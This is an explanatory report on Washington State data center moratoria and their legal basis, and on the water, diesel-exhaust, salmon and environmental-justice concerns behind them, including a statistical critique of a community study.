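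In July the council approved rate increases that will add about $10 a month to the average customer's bill in each of the two years, according to KIRO 7's *Council approves 9.5% Seattle City Light rate hikes* (2026). It is unclear whether the final ordinance included the separate rate. No company had built any of the five data centers, so the increases are not evidence that the centers raised anyone's bill.

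### How a city or county adopts a moratorium

Seattle relied on a state statute, the Washington State Legislature's *RCW 36.70A.390 Moratoria, interim zoning controls* (2023), which lets a city or county adopt a moratorium and hold the public hearing within 60 days afterward. The council must also adopt findings of fact that justify the moratorium, either before the hearing or immediately after it. Seattle held its hearing in mid-July, and some residents repeated their fears about electric bills and the city's resources, according to KIRO 7's *Seattle City Council holds public hearing on future of AI data centers* (2026).

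A moratorium can last six months, or up to a year if the city or county has a work plan for studies that need the extra time. The council can renew it for six months at a time, with a new hearing and new findings before each renewal. The statute sets no limit on the number of renewals. Two other statutes, *RCW 35A.63.220* for many smaller cities and *RCW 36.70.795* for counties, have nearly the same terms.

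The Seattle City Council also needed a three-quarters vote, or seven of its nine members, to declare an emergency and put the ordinance into effect as soon as the mayor signed it. Ordinary legislation would have given developers more time to apply.

Courts can still strike down a moratorium that goes on too long. In a 2002 case about land around Lake Tahoe, the US Supreme Court said a halt of more than a year might deserve "special skepticism", as quoted in *Chapter 23 Land Use Moratoria*. But the court did not set a one-year limit, because a lower court had found that the 32 months planners took were not unreasonable. The statewide halt that environmental justice groups now want would last 36 months, four months longer than the one in that case.

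### Vested rights and projects already in line

The law allows a council to adopt a moratorium before holding a hearing largely because of vested rights. A Washington city must judge a complete building permit application by the rules in force when the developer filed it. Many other states protect a project from rule changes only after its owner has a permit and has started building. If a Washington council announced a moratorium in advance, developers could first file applications that the moratorium could not block.

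The companies behind the five Seattle proposals probably had no vested rights, because asking a utility about power does not give a developer one. By late April they had not formally applied even for electric service, and Wilson said the city had not permitted any new data centers.

Digital Realty, a Texas company, has a better case. Eleven days before the vote, it filed plans to replace a former Bed Bath & Beyond store at 301 Virginia Street with a six-story building. Four floors would house a data center, and the rest would hold a lab, offices and shops, according to GeekWire. Wilson had first suggested a moratorium more than seven weeks before the council acted, so the company had some warning.

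A spokesperson for the city's permit department told KIRO 7 that the project could go ahead if all its paperwork and permits were in place before the moratorium. That sounds stricter than the usual rule, which protects a complete application even before the city issues the permit. Digital Realty had applied for a Master Use Permit, Seattle's land-use approval, so whether the project can go ahead may depend on whether that application was complete and what rights it gives under city law. GeekWire wrote that the dispute could end up in court.

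The company also said the building would serve hundreds of businesses and would not be an AI data center. Under the ordinance, the moratorium depends on electrical capacity, not on what the servers do, and it does not apply if the building needs 20 MVA or less.

### Spokane

Spokane's moratorium also began with a utility. According to *Data center pause clouds Spokane's future* (Stephens, 2026), Avista had been in talks with a possible "large load" customer that turned out to be a data center, and it put the talks on hold after a public outcry. On June 22 the city council voted 6 to 1 for a one-year moratorium. The council described it as covering building permits for new data centers (Spokane City Council, 2026), but the official title in the council's meeting record also covers expansions.

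Spokane's citywide halt could also affect factories and laboratories, many of which have their own computer rooms. Seattle had avoided this problem with its size threshold. Councilmember Michael Cathcart worried that the ordinance would apply to companies in Spokane's new aerospace technology hub. The council adopted an amendment from Councilmember Zack Zappone on buildings that combine a data center with other work, such as manufacturing. Cathcart thought it was still unclear and cast the only vote against the moratorium, according to *Spokane bans data center construction for the next year* (Billingham, Nadvornick and colleagues, 2026).

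The amendment also required the city's climate board and planning commission to draw up a policy framework. In July, after the hearing date set in the ordinance, Mayor Lisa Brown assigned city staff to help both bodies study water use, wastewater and noise, according to the City of Spokane's *Mayor Brown Launches Data Center Work Group Following Adoption of One-Year Moratorium* (2026).

Dan Diorio of the Data Center Coalition called the halt a "knee-jerk reaction" and told Stephens that companies could "simply take Spokane out of the conversation". He said a modern data center campus requires a minimum investment of about $1 billion. Companies prefer places with predictable rules, so a city that wants a campus does risk losing one, but this is a weaker objection to the halt if the council hasn't decided whether it wants one.

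Councilmember Kate Telis reminded supporters that the city does not control all the land above its aquifer. Residents took their campaign to Spokane County (Hedge, 2026, *Spokane County residents mobilize as data centers eye region*). The county commissioners adopted their own pause and voted unanimously on October 20 to extend it from December 15, 2026, to June 1, 2027 (KXLY, 2026, *Spokane County extends data center construction pause until June 2027*). In February, the state House had tried to give the county a new tax break for data centers.

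### Cle Elum and the 2002 agreement

Cle Elum, a small city in the mountains east of Seattle, adopted a six-month moratorium about three days after hearing of a proposed data center. Blue Fern Development presented plans on July 28 for the 20 MW, 100,000-square-foot facility, which it called "research sized". The city council voted unanimously, citing water use, noise, heat, power demand and emergency generators, according to KPQ.

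The data center would cost about $200 million and stand next to a Puget Sound Energy substation in Bullfrog Flats, a 1,100-acre planned community. Its closed-loop cooling system would reuse water to limit consumption. Nearly 4,500 people signed a petition against it, partly because it would be close to the city's schools, according to *Washington Officials Introduce Data Center Moratorium to Block 20MW Project* (Oladimeji, 2026).

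Puget Sound Energy supported the project, saying that serving 20 MW would not affect the supply for Cle Elum's residents and that the owners would pay for any new infrastructure. Its assurances address most of the argument about electric bills, at least for local equipment, but not the concerns about generators and noise near schools.

Cle Elum's quick moratorium may not stop Blue Fern. The city approved Bullfrog Flats in 2002 and lists a development agreement from that year, amended in 2017. A development agreement is a contract between a city and a developer that fixes the rules for a site, often for many years. If this one covers the data center, Cle Elum may have to review the project under the old rules.

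The dispute therefore depends on whether a data center is a use the agreement allows. The approved plan includes a 75-acre light industrial business park. MRSC notes that Washington's local governments have usually treated data centers as a permitted use in commercial and industrial areas, which supports Blue Fern's case. The city could argue that nobody in 2002 envisioned a 20 MW building with emergency generators. The council scheduled a hearing for September 8, and the original moratorium expires around the end of January 2027.

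### Other cities and counties

Skagit County, north of Seattle, halted new data centers before Seattle did. By June 4 it had told its planners to write siting rules, according to Seattle DJC's *Skagit County halts new data centers* (2026). Its six-month moratorium covers unincorporated areas, which are outside any city. Nobody had formally proposed a data center there, but officials wanted to protect farmland, according to KIRO 7's *Skagit County hits pause on building data centers to protect farmlands* (2026).

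Federal Way, south of Seattle, unanimously adopted a one-year moratorium because its code had no rules on data centers, according to the Federal Way Mirror's *FW city council passes 12-month moratorium on data centers* (2026). In August, Pierce County paused new and expanded data centers of more than 10 MW in its unincorporated areas, according to Seattle DJC's *Pierce Co. puts pause on data centers* (2026). The 10 MW threshold is half of Seattle's and would cover a project the size of Blue Fern's. MRSC's August list also includes Burien, Marysville, Renton, Moses Lake and Snohomish County. *Data center moratorium in Skamania* (Walker and Zeigenfuss, 2026) reports that Skamania County, on the Columbia River, had joined them by September 1.

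Some places have used ordinary zoning instead of moratoria. Milton, near Tacoma, prohibits data centers everywhere in the city. Lewis County allows them in two industrial zones under rules on noise, vibration and lighting. Warden, in Grant County, requires written proof that a project meets the public utility district's requirements. These rules have no expiration date, and a developer can read them before buying land.

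### Maine and New York

Maine came close to adopting the first statewide moratorium. Governor Janet Mills vetoed the bill, LD 307, on April 24, 2026, because it had no exemption for a $550 million project in Jay, a former mill town that she said "needs those jobs". Davis Wright Tremaine wrote that Mills did not oppose a moratorium as such. At the same time, she signed a law excluding data centers from Maine's business development tax incentives and announced plans for a study council.

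On July 14, New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed an executive order that pauses permits for data centers drawing 50 MW or more for up to a year while the state writes rules on electricity costs and the environment. Tech Policy Press' *How to Use Your Community’s Data Center Moratorium* called it the country's first statewide moratorium on hyperscale data centers.

New York's threshold is two and a half times Seattle's and five times Pierce County's. It would not have stopped the Cle Elum project, but the five Seattle proposals averaged 74 MW, so at least some would have exceeded it. A threshold this high lets hospitals, universities and small computing companies keep building, but it also allows a 49 MW data center, which is a very large customer for a small utility.

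Oregon has no statewide moratorium. In July, Hillsboro, the center of the state's technology industry, became the first Oregon city to stop new land-use applications for data centers, according to *Hillsboro approves data center moratorium* (Bartholomew, 2026). The city's moratorium lasts 120 days. Nationwide, a Bipartisan Policy Center report counted 54 local moratoria and at least 15 states that had considered a statewide one, according to S&P Global.

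### Public opinion

In a Gallup poll from the first half of March, seven in ten Americans opposed building AI data centers in their own communities. In an Economist/YouGov poll in May, 71 percent thought AI was moving too fast, and 63 percent thought it was unlikely to bring economic gains that benefit everyone. Sundberg cited both polls.

Both polls are national, so they are only a rough guide to what Washington voters think. Gallup also asked about people's own communities. Someone who opposes a data center nearby may welcome one in another county, especially if it pays taxes there, and might not support a statewide halt. The 98,000 emails to Seattle's council show that opponents were well organized and motivated, but an email campaign reaches mostly people who already agree with it.

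### Where the projects go instead

The Seattle Times opinion piece *Seattle's data center moratorium* (2026) dismissed the city's halt as "symbolic politics". A moratorium gives a city time to write rules but doesn't reduce the demand for computing. Sundberg pointed out that Seattle's halt would not stop companies from building in nearby cities.

Washington had similar moratoria in 2018, when cheap hydropower attracted cryptocurrency miners, who run computers around the clock to earn digital money. Grant County PUD received 125 requests totaling more than 2,000 MW, about three quarters of them from cryptocurrency companies. *Washington Moratoria* lists ten cities, towns and counties, mostly in central Washington, that halted new mining that year.

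Several of these halts led to permanent rules. Wenatchee and East Wenatchee adopted zoning rules for mining and data centers in 2019, and East Wenatchee requires Douglas County PUD to verify the electrical load. Entiat extended its halt twice and then let it expire, apparently without permanent rules. Moses Lake replaced its moratorium with rules that cover data centers, but the city is on MRSC's 2026 list, so those rules may not have been enough. The inventory also records that one company, Salcido Enterprises, took a $100 million expansion outside Washington instead, though a single case doesn't show how often that happens.

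Moving a data center project shifts some of its harms more than others. Noise and generator exhaust move to the new site. The cost of a substation falls on customers of the utility that serves that site, which would be the same utility if a project moved from SoDo to Tukwila. The effect on wholesale power prices is nearly the same anywhere in the Northwest.

The new moratoria are concentrated around Puget Sound, where data centers are fewer and smaller than in central Washington. Quincy still allows data centers outright in one of its industrial zones, and Chelan County allows them in rural industrial areas. Stopping projects in Seattle and its suburbs could therefore send more of them to central Washington, which already has the most.

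This is a good argument for acting at the state level, though it supports statewide rules on rates and pollution as much as a statewide halt. Either would keep developers from seeking out the Washington counties with the loosest rules, but not from going to Oregon, as several technology companies did when Washington's tax exemption lapsed in 2011. Critics of moratoria also warn that limiting construction helps China compete in AI, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. That argument is stronger against the national halt that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed in March than against a local one, since most projects that Washington turned away could still be built elsewhere in the United States.

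The moratoria in Seattle, Spokane and Spokane County all expire in June 2027, one to two months after the Legislature is due to adjourn. If legislators pass statewide rules by then, the three governments can write local rules that match. Otherwise, they will need to finish their own rules or hold new hearings and renew the moratoria.

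## Effects on water, air and tribal resources

Besides electric bills, many people who asked for moratoria worried about water and diesel exhaust, and Cle Elum's council cited both when it halted new data centers. Most of the local evidence comes from Quincy, where large data centers have operated since 2007. The Yakama Nation is mainly concerned that rising demand for electricity can change how the Columbia River dams operate, which can kill salmon.

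### Cooling with water or with electricity

An evaporative cooling system carries heat away from a building by letting some of its water evaporate, so it needs a regular supply of new water. Air cooling uses fans and, on hot days, compressors like those in a home air conditioner. It needs little or no water but more electricity in hot weather.

A closed-loop system recirculates the same liquid past the servers. The heat still has to go outdoors, either through air-cooled equipment or an evaporative tower, which can use a lot of water. A promise of closed-loop cooling, such as Blue Fern's in Cle Elum, therefore doesn't by itself show how much water a site will use.

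Some data centers need water for only part of the year. Microsoft (2025) reports that its indirect evaporative coolers in Washington use water less than half the time, while its water-cooled chillers use it all year. According to Microsoft's *Partnering with the City of Quincy to open Washington's first industrial water reuse center*, outside air alone cools its data centers for an average of nine months a year.

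Using air cooling instead of evaporative cooling saves water but can greatly increase electricity use on hot days. An engineering study cited in the Yakama Nation's (2025) report to the governor and Legislature found that evaporative cooling adds a fairly steady 10 to 20 percent to servers' electricity use, while air cooling adds 55 percent in hot weather. A data center with 100 MW of servers would peak at 110 to 120 MW with evaporative cooling and 155 MW with air cooling.

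### Quincy's water

Quincy gets only 7.8 inches of rain a year and takes its drinking water from five wells up to 1,000 feet deep. The city pumps about 2.1 billion gallons a year, as much as a town of 30,000 people would normally need, according to *Water Reuse Case Study*, which the World Bank wrote for the US Environmental Protection Agency. Before a new reuse system opened in 2021, food processors used 57 percent of this water, homes and other businesses used 33 percent, and data centers used 10 percent, or about 210 million gallons. The Spokesman-Review's *Quincy debuts industrial wastewater reuse systems* put the data centers' share at 10 to 15 percent.

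Quincy built the reuse system partly because data centers were causing problems at the city's wastewater plant. The local groundwater is full of minerals, which become more concentrated each time some of the water evaporates. Data centers used the water four or five times and then sent it to the plant, which could not remove the minerals. The plant used treated water to refill the aquifer, and a visible crust formed on its recharge basins.

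The new system softens and filters Microsoft's used cooling water and returns it to the data center. Salty waste goes to lined ponds, where the remaining water evaporates. Microsoft paid the $31 million construction cost and covers the operating costs, while the city owns and runs the system.

Microsoft says its water recycling system in Quincy has cut its use of drinking water there by 97 percent. The system recycles about 138 million gallons a year, but it also takes 260 million gallons a year from an irrigation canal supplied by the Columbia River, mainly to replace water that evaporates. The canal water is more than all the city's data centers used to take from its wells, so much of the saving in groundwater comes from using river water instead.

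Microsoft also says the project returns about 1.5 million cubic meters (396 million gallons) of water a year "for community needs". That is almost exactly the sum of the recycled water and the canal water. If Microsoft calculated the figure this way, about two-thirds of the water it counts as returned is river water that its own data center uses.

The change helps protect the aquifer, but less so in a drought. During a hot, dry period in 2021, the irrigation district shut off the pumps that supplied canal water, and the system switched back to drinking-quality groundwater. When the EPA case study was written, data centers on the east side of Quincy still used groundwater for cooling because they were too far away to connect cheaply.

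By early 2026 Quincy had allocated almost all of its water, and farmers who relied on the canals faced rationing in the peak summer months, according to the Tulsa Flyer. Pat Haley, a former city administrator, wants to take canal water when farms need less of it, treat it and store it in the aquifer. Haley expects data centers to pay for the project, but neither Microsoft nor Sabey, another data center company in Quincy, would comment.

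### Missing data and the Virginia comparison

Washington has no statewide figure for data centers' water use because operators don't have to report it to the state. Quincy has an annual total of 210 million gallons, but it doesn't show how much data centers use on the hottest days, when farms and households also need the most water. Quincy's data centers would use about 575,000 gallons a day if their use were even throughout the year, or 1.15 million gallons a day if it all fell within six months.

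The Data Center Workgroup recommended the annual water reports that House Bill 2515 would later have required from large data centers. The Data Center Coalition objected that a rule for one industry "offers no value to understanding overall water use in the state". The coalition cited Virginia's legislative auditors, who found that 83 percent of data centers there used no more water than a large office building.

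The 83 percent figure is a share of data centers, not of the water they use. If 83 data centers each used 5 million gallons a year and another 17 each used 50 million, the 17 would use about two-thirds of the water. Virginia also gets more than 40 inches of rain a year, so the same amount of water use would matter less there than in Quincy. The finding shows that many data centers can operate without using much water, but it doesn't show whether Quincy's do.

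The coalition's argument about fairness is stronger. Food processors use almost six times as much of Quincy's water as data centers do, so a report on data centers alone would miss most of the industrial demand. The state could solve this by requiring every large industrial user to report. The coalition wanted an independent study of water use before any new rules, but that study would need much of the same data.

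### Diesel generators

Diesel generators release fine particles, which can reach deep into the lungs and increase the risk of cancer. They also release nitrogen dioxide, which can make breathing harder for people with asthma after as little as 30 minutes, according to the Washington Department of Ecology's *Diesel pollution from data centers*. The workgroup found that some cooling systems also release fluorinated greenhouse gases or chemicals that kill microbes.

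The number of generators has grown quickly. The state had permitted just over 300 at Quincy's data centers by June 2020, and the Tulsa Flyer reported 640 in early 2026. Loyd (2026), in *Air Quality Permitting Presentation*, counted 2,482 large generators at Oregon's data centers, with a combined capacity of 6,328 MW, up from 135 MW in 2012.

Most of these engines rarely run. Grant County PUD's power was available 99.9958 percent of the time from 2006 through 2016, or all but about 22 minutes a year. The Washington Department of Ecology's *Health Risks from Diesel Emissions in the Quincy Area* (2020) lists 2.6 hours of unplanned outages at Microsoft's first Quincy campus over ten years, contrary to Haley's statement to the Tulsa Flyer that the data centers had never lost power.

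Testing and maintenance therefore account for much of the engines' running time. H5, another company in Quincy, planned up to 18 hours a year per engine for this work, according to the Washington Department of Ecology. A rule requiring data centers to leave the grid during power shortages could make the engines run more.

### How the state limits the risk

The Department of Ecology issues air permits for data centers in Grant, Chelan and Douglas counties. A company must first estimate how much its new engines would pollute the surrounding air. If the estimate is above a screening level, the company must also assess the health risks.

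The department can approve a project at this stage if it adds no more than 10 cancer cases per million people exposed over a lifetime. The department must also find that the engines use the best available pollution controls and that other health risks are acceptable. A project above the cancer limit needs a special decision and a public hearing.

The calculation assumes that breathing one microgram of diesel particles per cubic meter of air for 70 years causes 300 extra cancer cases per million people. The limit of 10 cases per million therefore corresponds to about 0.033 micrograms per cubic meter. The department's estimates probably overstate the risk to most people, because they assume that residents spend their whole lives at home. But the danger of diesel particles is uncertain, and federal scientists have suggested values from one-thirtieth of the state's to about three times as high.

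The limit applies to each project separately, and in 2020 state law set no maximum for the combined risk from several projects. In 2017 Vantage proposed 17 generators with an estimated added risk of 9.9 per million, according to the Columbia Basin Herald. Four such projects could add almost 40 per million at the same house without any of them exceeding the limit.

### What the state found in Quincy

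Quincy residents appealed several data center permits, and in 2012 a state appeals board ordered a study of diesel pollution from all sources in the area. The data center companies submitted one in 2018. The department then corrected some errors and published its own analysis in 2020. The table shows the department's estimates of lifetime cancer risk at the existing home most exposed to data center exhaust, in extra cases per million people.

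| Use of data center engines | Risk from data centers | Risk from all diesel sources |
|---|---|---|
| Actual use in 2016 | 11 | 42 |
| All permitted engines installed and used at 2016 rates | 19 | 51 |
| All permitted engines used as much as allowed for 70 years | 40 | 72 |

In 2016 data centers released only 12 percent of the diesel particles that their permits allowed, so the first two rows are much more realistic than the third. The data centers accounted for about 13 percent of diesel particles in the area, and trucks, trains and farm equipment produced most of the rest.

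Based on actual engine use, the highest risk at any home was 67 per million. That home was near a highway, and data centers contributed 0.5 of the 67. The Washington Department of Ecology also found that diesel pollution at Quincy's most affected home was lower than in about three-quarters of the state's communities. Its air monitor recorded no violations of federal standards for fine particles or nitrogen dioxide through 2018.

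This is good evidence that data centers were not Quincy's main source of diesel pollution at the time. But the study covered only engines permitted before October 23, 2018, and the number of engines has more than doubled since. The department warned that the combined risk could eventually exceed 100 per million in some places. It also expected data centers' share of the pollution to grow as cleaner trucks and farm equipment replaced older ones.

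Hundreds of engines might run at once during a long power outage. *Second Tier Toxics Review Petition for Sabey Intergate Quincy Data Center* (Hanlon-Meyer, 2025) found that nitrogen dioxide from Sabey's generators could then reach levels that might affect people with respiratory problems. The department considered this risk acceptable because Grant County's power is so reliable.

### Sabey's expansion

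That review covered 13 new generators at Sabey's Quincy campus, which already had permits for 96. The new engines would add less than one cancer case per million, while diesel particles in the area already pose a risk of about 42 per million. An earlier Sabey expansion was estimated to add 5.6 per million, according to the Washington Department of Ecology (2020).

The Washington Department of Ecology received 106 comments on the new generators. Many people objected that it was judging each expansion separately and ignoring the total effect. The department replied in its *Response to Comments* (2026) that the air quality model included existing pollution. The test for short-term nitrogen dioxide did include it, and the predicted total was 171 micrograms per cubic meter against a federal limit of 188, which leaves little room for further expansion. But the cancer limit applied only to the 13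 new engines.

Commenters also asked for cleaner equipment. Sabey estimated that filters would cost about $317,000 per ton of particles removed, and the department generally considers anything above about $14,000 per ton too expensive. The cost per ton is high because the engines run so little. Sabey agreed to limit them to an average of 25 hours a year each. If its estimate assumed that limit, each engine would have to run about 570 hours a year for the cost to fall to $14,000 per ton.

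The Washington Department of Ecology approved the generators on April 6, 2026, in *Approval Order No. 26AQ-E016* (2026). The generators must meet the federal Tier 2 emissions standard, which is less strict than the newer Tier 4 standard.

### A group permit for new generators

The Department of Ecology has also drafted a "general order", a single permit that many similar projects can use. It would cover data centers near Quincy, East Wenatchee and Malaga, with up to 21 generators at each facility. All the engines would have to meet the Tier 4 standard. The Washington Department of Ecology's *Health Impact Assessment Data Center General Order* (2025) proposed these limits on their use:

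| Distance from engine exhaust to homes | Maximum hours per engine each year |
|---|---|
| 120 to 180 meters | 50 |
| 200 to 280 meters | 75 |
| 320 to 400 meters | 100 |

The required distance within each range depends on local conditions. The Washington Department of Ecology calculated that these limits would keep the added cancer risk from each facility at or below five per million, half the usual maximum. Each facility could use the order only once, according to the department, so a company could not keep using it to add groups of 21 engines. Two neighboring facilities could still each add a risk of five per million. In December 2025, the workgroup described the order as still in development.

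The order would bring nearby residents cleaner engines than the ones Sabey received permission to install. In return, a company that met the order's conditions would not have to prepare its own health assessment.

The state's cancer estimates also leave out ozone, which forms when nitrogen oxides react with other pollutants in sunlight. Clean Wisconsin's *Stop unchecked data center development* estimated that diesel generators at one very large data center in Wisconsin could cause $960,000 to $1.29 million in health costs a year, mostly from ozone. This suggests that a study of cancer risk near the generators can miss much of the harm, though the estimate comes from an environmental group that opposes rapid data center growth, and the result could be quite different in central Washington.

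### Salmon and the dams

In 1855 treaties with the United States, the Yakama Nation and three other Columbia Basin tribes kept their rights to salmon and other resources. Federal courts have repeatedly upheld these rights. About 10 to 16 million salmon and steelhead returned to the basin each year when the treaties were signed, compared with about 2 million today. The Northwest Power and Conservation Council has attributed 5 to 11 million of the annual loss to hydroelectric dams.

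Young salmon have to pass these dams on their way to the ocean. Sending water through the turbines produces electricity but kills some of the fish. Operators can also "spill" water over the dam, which is safer for fish but produces no power. In a power emergency, they can send that water through the turbines instead to generate more electricity. The Yakama Nation argues that data centers will make these emergencies more common.

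The Council tries to keep the chance of a power shortage in any year at or below 5 percent. In a 2024 analysis, it found that the chance would be 13.3 percent in 2029 if data centers grew as fast as in utilities' highest forecasts. That would mean a shortage about once every seven or eight years, instead of once every 20. Duplicate requests for power may have made those forecasts too high. New power plants or batteries could reduce the risk.

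Data centers could harm salmon even without an emergency. When operators increase a dam's output to meet peak demand, river levels and flows change quickly. These changes slow young salmon in the reservoirs, where warm water and predators such as walleye can kill them. Air-cooled data centers save water in Quincy, but they would add to peak demand on hot days and could make conditions worse for fish in the Columbia.

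The workgroup agreed with the Yakama Nation's basic argument, finding that added demand for hydropower was "likely contrary to" efforts by tribes and the state to restore healthy fisheries. The Yakama Nation did not estimate how many more salmon would die for each new data center, and the number would depend heavily on where the power came from.

More demand for electricity could also make it harder to remove dams. The Columbia River Inter-Tribal Fish Commission, which represents the four treaty tribes, wants to breach four dams on the lower Snake River. The dams together produce about 700 average megawatts, which the region would have to replace while finding power for new data centers.

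### What the Yakama Nation recommends

The most demanding of the report's 36 recommendations is that utilities and regulators make sure there is enough power for a data center, including at times of peak demand, before construction begins. The company would then have to show that it had a reliable supply before opening. Where power is short, this could delay projects as effectively as a moratorium, but a developer could end the delay by finding new power.

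The Yakama Nation also wants the state to:

- refuse water to data centers unless they can show that it will not harm streams or city supplies
- require the most efficient cooling available, with batteries or other measures to offset peaks where evaporative cooling is not possible
- make consultation with tribes mandatory when it reviews data centers and the power lines that serve them
- end the tax breaks unless independent evidence shows that they are needed and data centers meet conditions that protect salmon, water and other customers

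Saving water and reducing strain on the power grid could conflict in a dry place like Quincy, where the cooling method that is best for the grid uses the most water. Batteries would help with peaks in electricity demand, though they would add to the cost.

The workgroup's plan to speed up permits for clean power and transmission also conflicts with the Yakama Nation's opposition to exempting new projects from environmental review. These projects can damage cultural sites and the places where tribal members gather traditional foods. The Nation does not oppose clean power itself. Its utility wants to build solar panels over irrigation canals, but Bonneville said the project would need a $130 million substation.

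The Yakama Nation does not reject all data centers. It says that several tribes, including itself, are studying whether to build them on tribal land.

### Effects that no single permit covers

The workgroup found that several data centers in one area can have a combined effect on air, water, traffic and cultural resources. It recommended that the Department of Ecology study these effects and write guidelines for choosing sites and running data centers. It also wanted companies to publish a sustainability report before construction and update it whenever they replaced equipment.

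The Data Center Coalition said the last requirement would be unworkable because data centers replace servers continually and might have to update their reports every week. That was a reasonable objection, and House Bill 2515 dealt with it by requiring updates every three years instead.

Climate Jobs Washington and the building trades council opposed the study, arguing that the State Environmental Policy Act, which requires agencies to consider a project's environmental effects before approving it, already covered these issues. Sabey's expansion shows why the act may not be enough. Quincy reviewed the new building in 2021 and decided it did not need a full environmental impact statement. When people later raised concerns about water, electricity and wildlife, the Washington Department of Ecology replied that its air permit covered only emissions from the 13 generators and that other programs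 or agencies were responsible for the rest.

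## The environmental justice case for a statewide moratorium, July to November 2026

In late July 2026, Front and Centered published *Communities Centered: Frontline Perspectives on Hyperscale Data Centers in Washington State*. Inside Climate News called it the first comprehensive study of the state's data centers and the communities around them. The group concluded that data centers are disproportionately in places where many people of color live, and it suggested a moratorium on hyperscale development. By November it was asking for a three-year halt to all new data centers.

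### The study

Front and Centered compared its list of 81 data centers with the state's Environmental Health Disparities map, which ranks areas from 1 to 10 by pollution and how vulnerable the residents are. Nearly half of the data centers were in areas ranked 7 or higher. More than half were in areas with the highest proportions of people of color.

The group also interviewed nearly 30 organizations, including the nonprofit Immigrant Guide. Its program manager, Sibongile Chadyiwa, said at a public briefing that many families already have to choose between paying for electricity, groceries and rent. Chadyiwa did not oppose technology but said growth should never come at the expense of these families.

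The interviews are good evidence of what community groups fear, but weaker evidence of how many residents share those fears, because the groups are not a random sample of the public. The interviews also can't show whether data centers have raised anyone's electric bill, and most studies of past prices found little sign that they have.

The report is also the source of the claim that companies reported almost $200 million in data center tax breaks in 2025. Sundberg asked the governor's office why this was so much more than the state expects to save by ending the breaks, and got no answer.

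### How the state's map works

The map covers 1,772 census tracts, averaging about 5,000 residents each. *Washington Environmental Health Disparities Map* (Doubleday, Flanagan and colleagues, 2026) describes its 25 measures. Some are about pollution, such as diesel exhaust, wildfire smoke and nearby waste sites. Others are about the residents, including poverty, education and deaths from heart disease. Front and Centered helped develop the map.

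The state ranks every tract from 1 to 10 on each measure. It averages related measures, combines them into one score for pollution and one for the population's vulnerability, and multiplies the two. A tract with a pollution score of 6 and a population score of 8 gets 48, while a tract with scores of 8 and 5 gets 40. The first tract ranks higher even though it has less pollution, because its residents are more vulnerable.

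Finally, the state sorts the tracts by this result into ten groups of about 177. Since the groups are the same size, 40 percent of tracts will always rank 7 or higher, however clean or polluted Washington is. Doubleday and colleagues warn that a tract's rank does not show how likely its residents are to develop diseases such as cancer, though Inside Climate News wrote that a score of 7 or above "indicates high negative health impacts".

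The state uses a stricter cutoff for "highly impacted" communities, whose tracts must rank 9 or 10 or include tribal land, according to the Washington State Department of Health's *Using the Environmental Health Disparities Map and Supplemental Tools* (2026). A cutoff of 7 is still defensible. The state transportation department, for example, gave extra points to tracts ranked 6 or higher on the map's measures when it looked for places to improve walking and cycling. But counting data centers in highly impacted tracts would give more information about the communities that state law is meant to protect.

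### Is "nearly half" more than chance?

If companies had picked tracts at random, about 32 of the 81 data centers would be in tracts ranked 7 or higher. The study found "nearly half" there, which is at most 40, or no more than eight more than expected.

A difference of that size could be due to chance. If data centers were placed at random, the count in these tracts would typically vary by about 4.4 in either direction (the square root of 81 × 0.4 × 0.6), and it would reach 40 or more about 5 or 6 percent of the time. If the true count was 38, the probability of a count at least that high is about 12 percent. Researchers usually want this probability to be below 5 percent before they rule out chance.

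The result on race could be much stronger, depending on where the "highest proportions" category begins, which Inside Climate News did not say. The table shows the probability that random placement would put at least 41 of the 81 data centers in that category.

| Tracts in the "highest" category | Data centers expected by chance | Probability of 41 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Top 50 percent | 40.5 | 50 percent |
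| Top 40 percent | 32.4 | About 3 percent |
| Top 30 percent | 24.3 | Less than 0.1 percent |
| Top 20 percent | 16.2 | Far less than 0.1 percent |

If the group also used ranks 7 to 10 for race, the second row applies, and the evidence is only a little better than for the health ranks. The share of people of color is one of the 25 measures behind the overall rank, so a tract with a high share is more likely to have a high overall rank, and the second finding doesn't independently confirm the first.

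### Why 81 data centers are not 81 separate cases

These probabilities hold only if each company chose its site independently, but data centers cluster because companies want the same cheap power and transmission lines. Several companies followed Microsoft to Quincy within about a year.

Quincy has roughly 8,500 residents, enough for about two average tracts. If 20 of the 81 data centers were in one Quincy tract ranked 7, a small change in the data that moved the tract to rank 6 would reduce the statewide total from 40 data centers (49 percent) to 20 (25 percent).

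The number of data centers in Quincy is uncertain. *Are data centers good or bad?* (Elfers, 2026) puts it at 29, but MRSC gives the same count for large data centers operating in the whole state.

Clustering makes a lopsided result more likely to occur by chance. If the 81 data centers came in 27 groups of three, with each group in a single tract, random placement would put 40 or more in tracts ranked 7 or higher about 14 percent of the time. The race result would be just as uncertain if "highest" meant the top 40 percent of tracts, but still very unlikely to be due to chance if it meant the top 20 percent.

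Front and Centered could test this by counting tracts instead of data centers. It could also weight each site by its megawatts or number of diesel generators, since a server room in an office building affects its neighbors much less than a large campus does.

Random placement is also an unrealistic comparison, because data centers usually go on commercial or industrial land, and many industrial areas already rank high due to nearby waste sites and heavy traffic. Comparing data centers with warehouses and factories would show whether data centers are built in different places than other industries' facilities.

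State law defines environmental justice as fair treatment and meaningful involvement in environmental decisions, so residents can have a complaint without showing that a company chose their neighborhood because of who lives there. An industry can add to an unfair pattern that others created just by following old zoning.

National research is mixed. The Consumer Federation of America (2025) cites a study that found data centers were not concentrated overall in tracts with high environmental justice scores, but were strongly linked with social vulnerability, such as poverty and low education. Nearly half of the data centers were in tracts above the national level of vulnerability. If that level is the median, chance alone would again put about half of them there.

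The Environmental Data & Governance Initiative's *Communities Close to EPA-Regulated Data Centers Face Heightened Air Pollution* found that people living within a mile of the data centers it examined were usually not disproportionately poor. Pollution exposure was highest around data centers in large urban areas, where traffic and other industries also pollute the air.

### From location to harm

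Even a strong statistical link would show only that data centers and burdened communities are in the same places. A rural tract can cover many square miles, and the risk from exhaust falls quickly with distance from a generator. In Quincy, trucks, trains and farm equipment produced most of the diesel particles that the state measured in 2016.

Electric bills depend even less on which tract a family lives in. A Grant County family 20 miles from the nearest data center pays the same household rates as one next door. Higher bills would hurt poor families most, wherever they live in the utility's territory, so the map is the wrong tool for measuring that harm. It is better suited to measuring noise, exhaust and the loss of land to new power lines. Some Grant County residents told Inside Climate News that they were losing land as the county expanded its transmission system.

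Jamie Hearn, Front and Centered's policy counsel, argues that these effects have to be considered together. Hearn told KIRO 7 that they "compound existing harms that these communities are already facing". This is probably true in some cases, since nitrogen dioxide from generators is more dangerous to people who have asthma, and a family behind on rent is less able to pay a higher electric bill.

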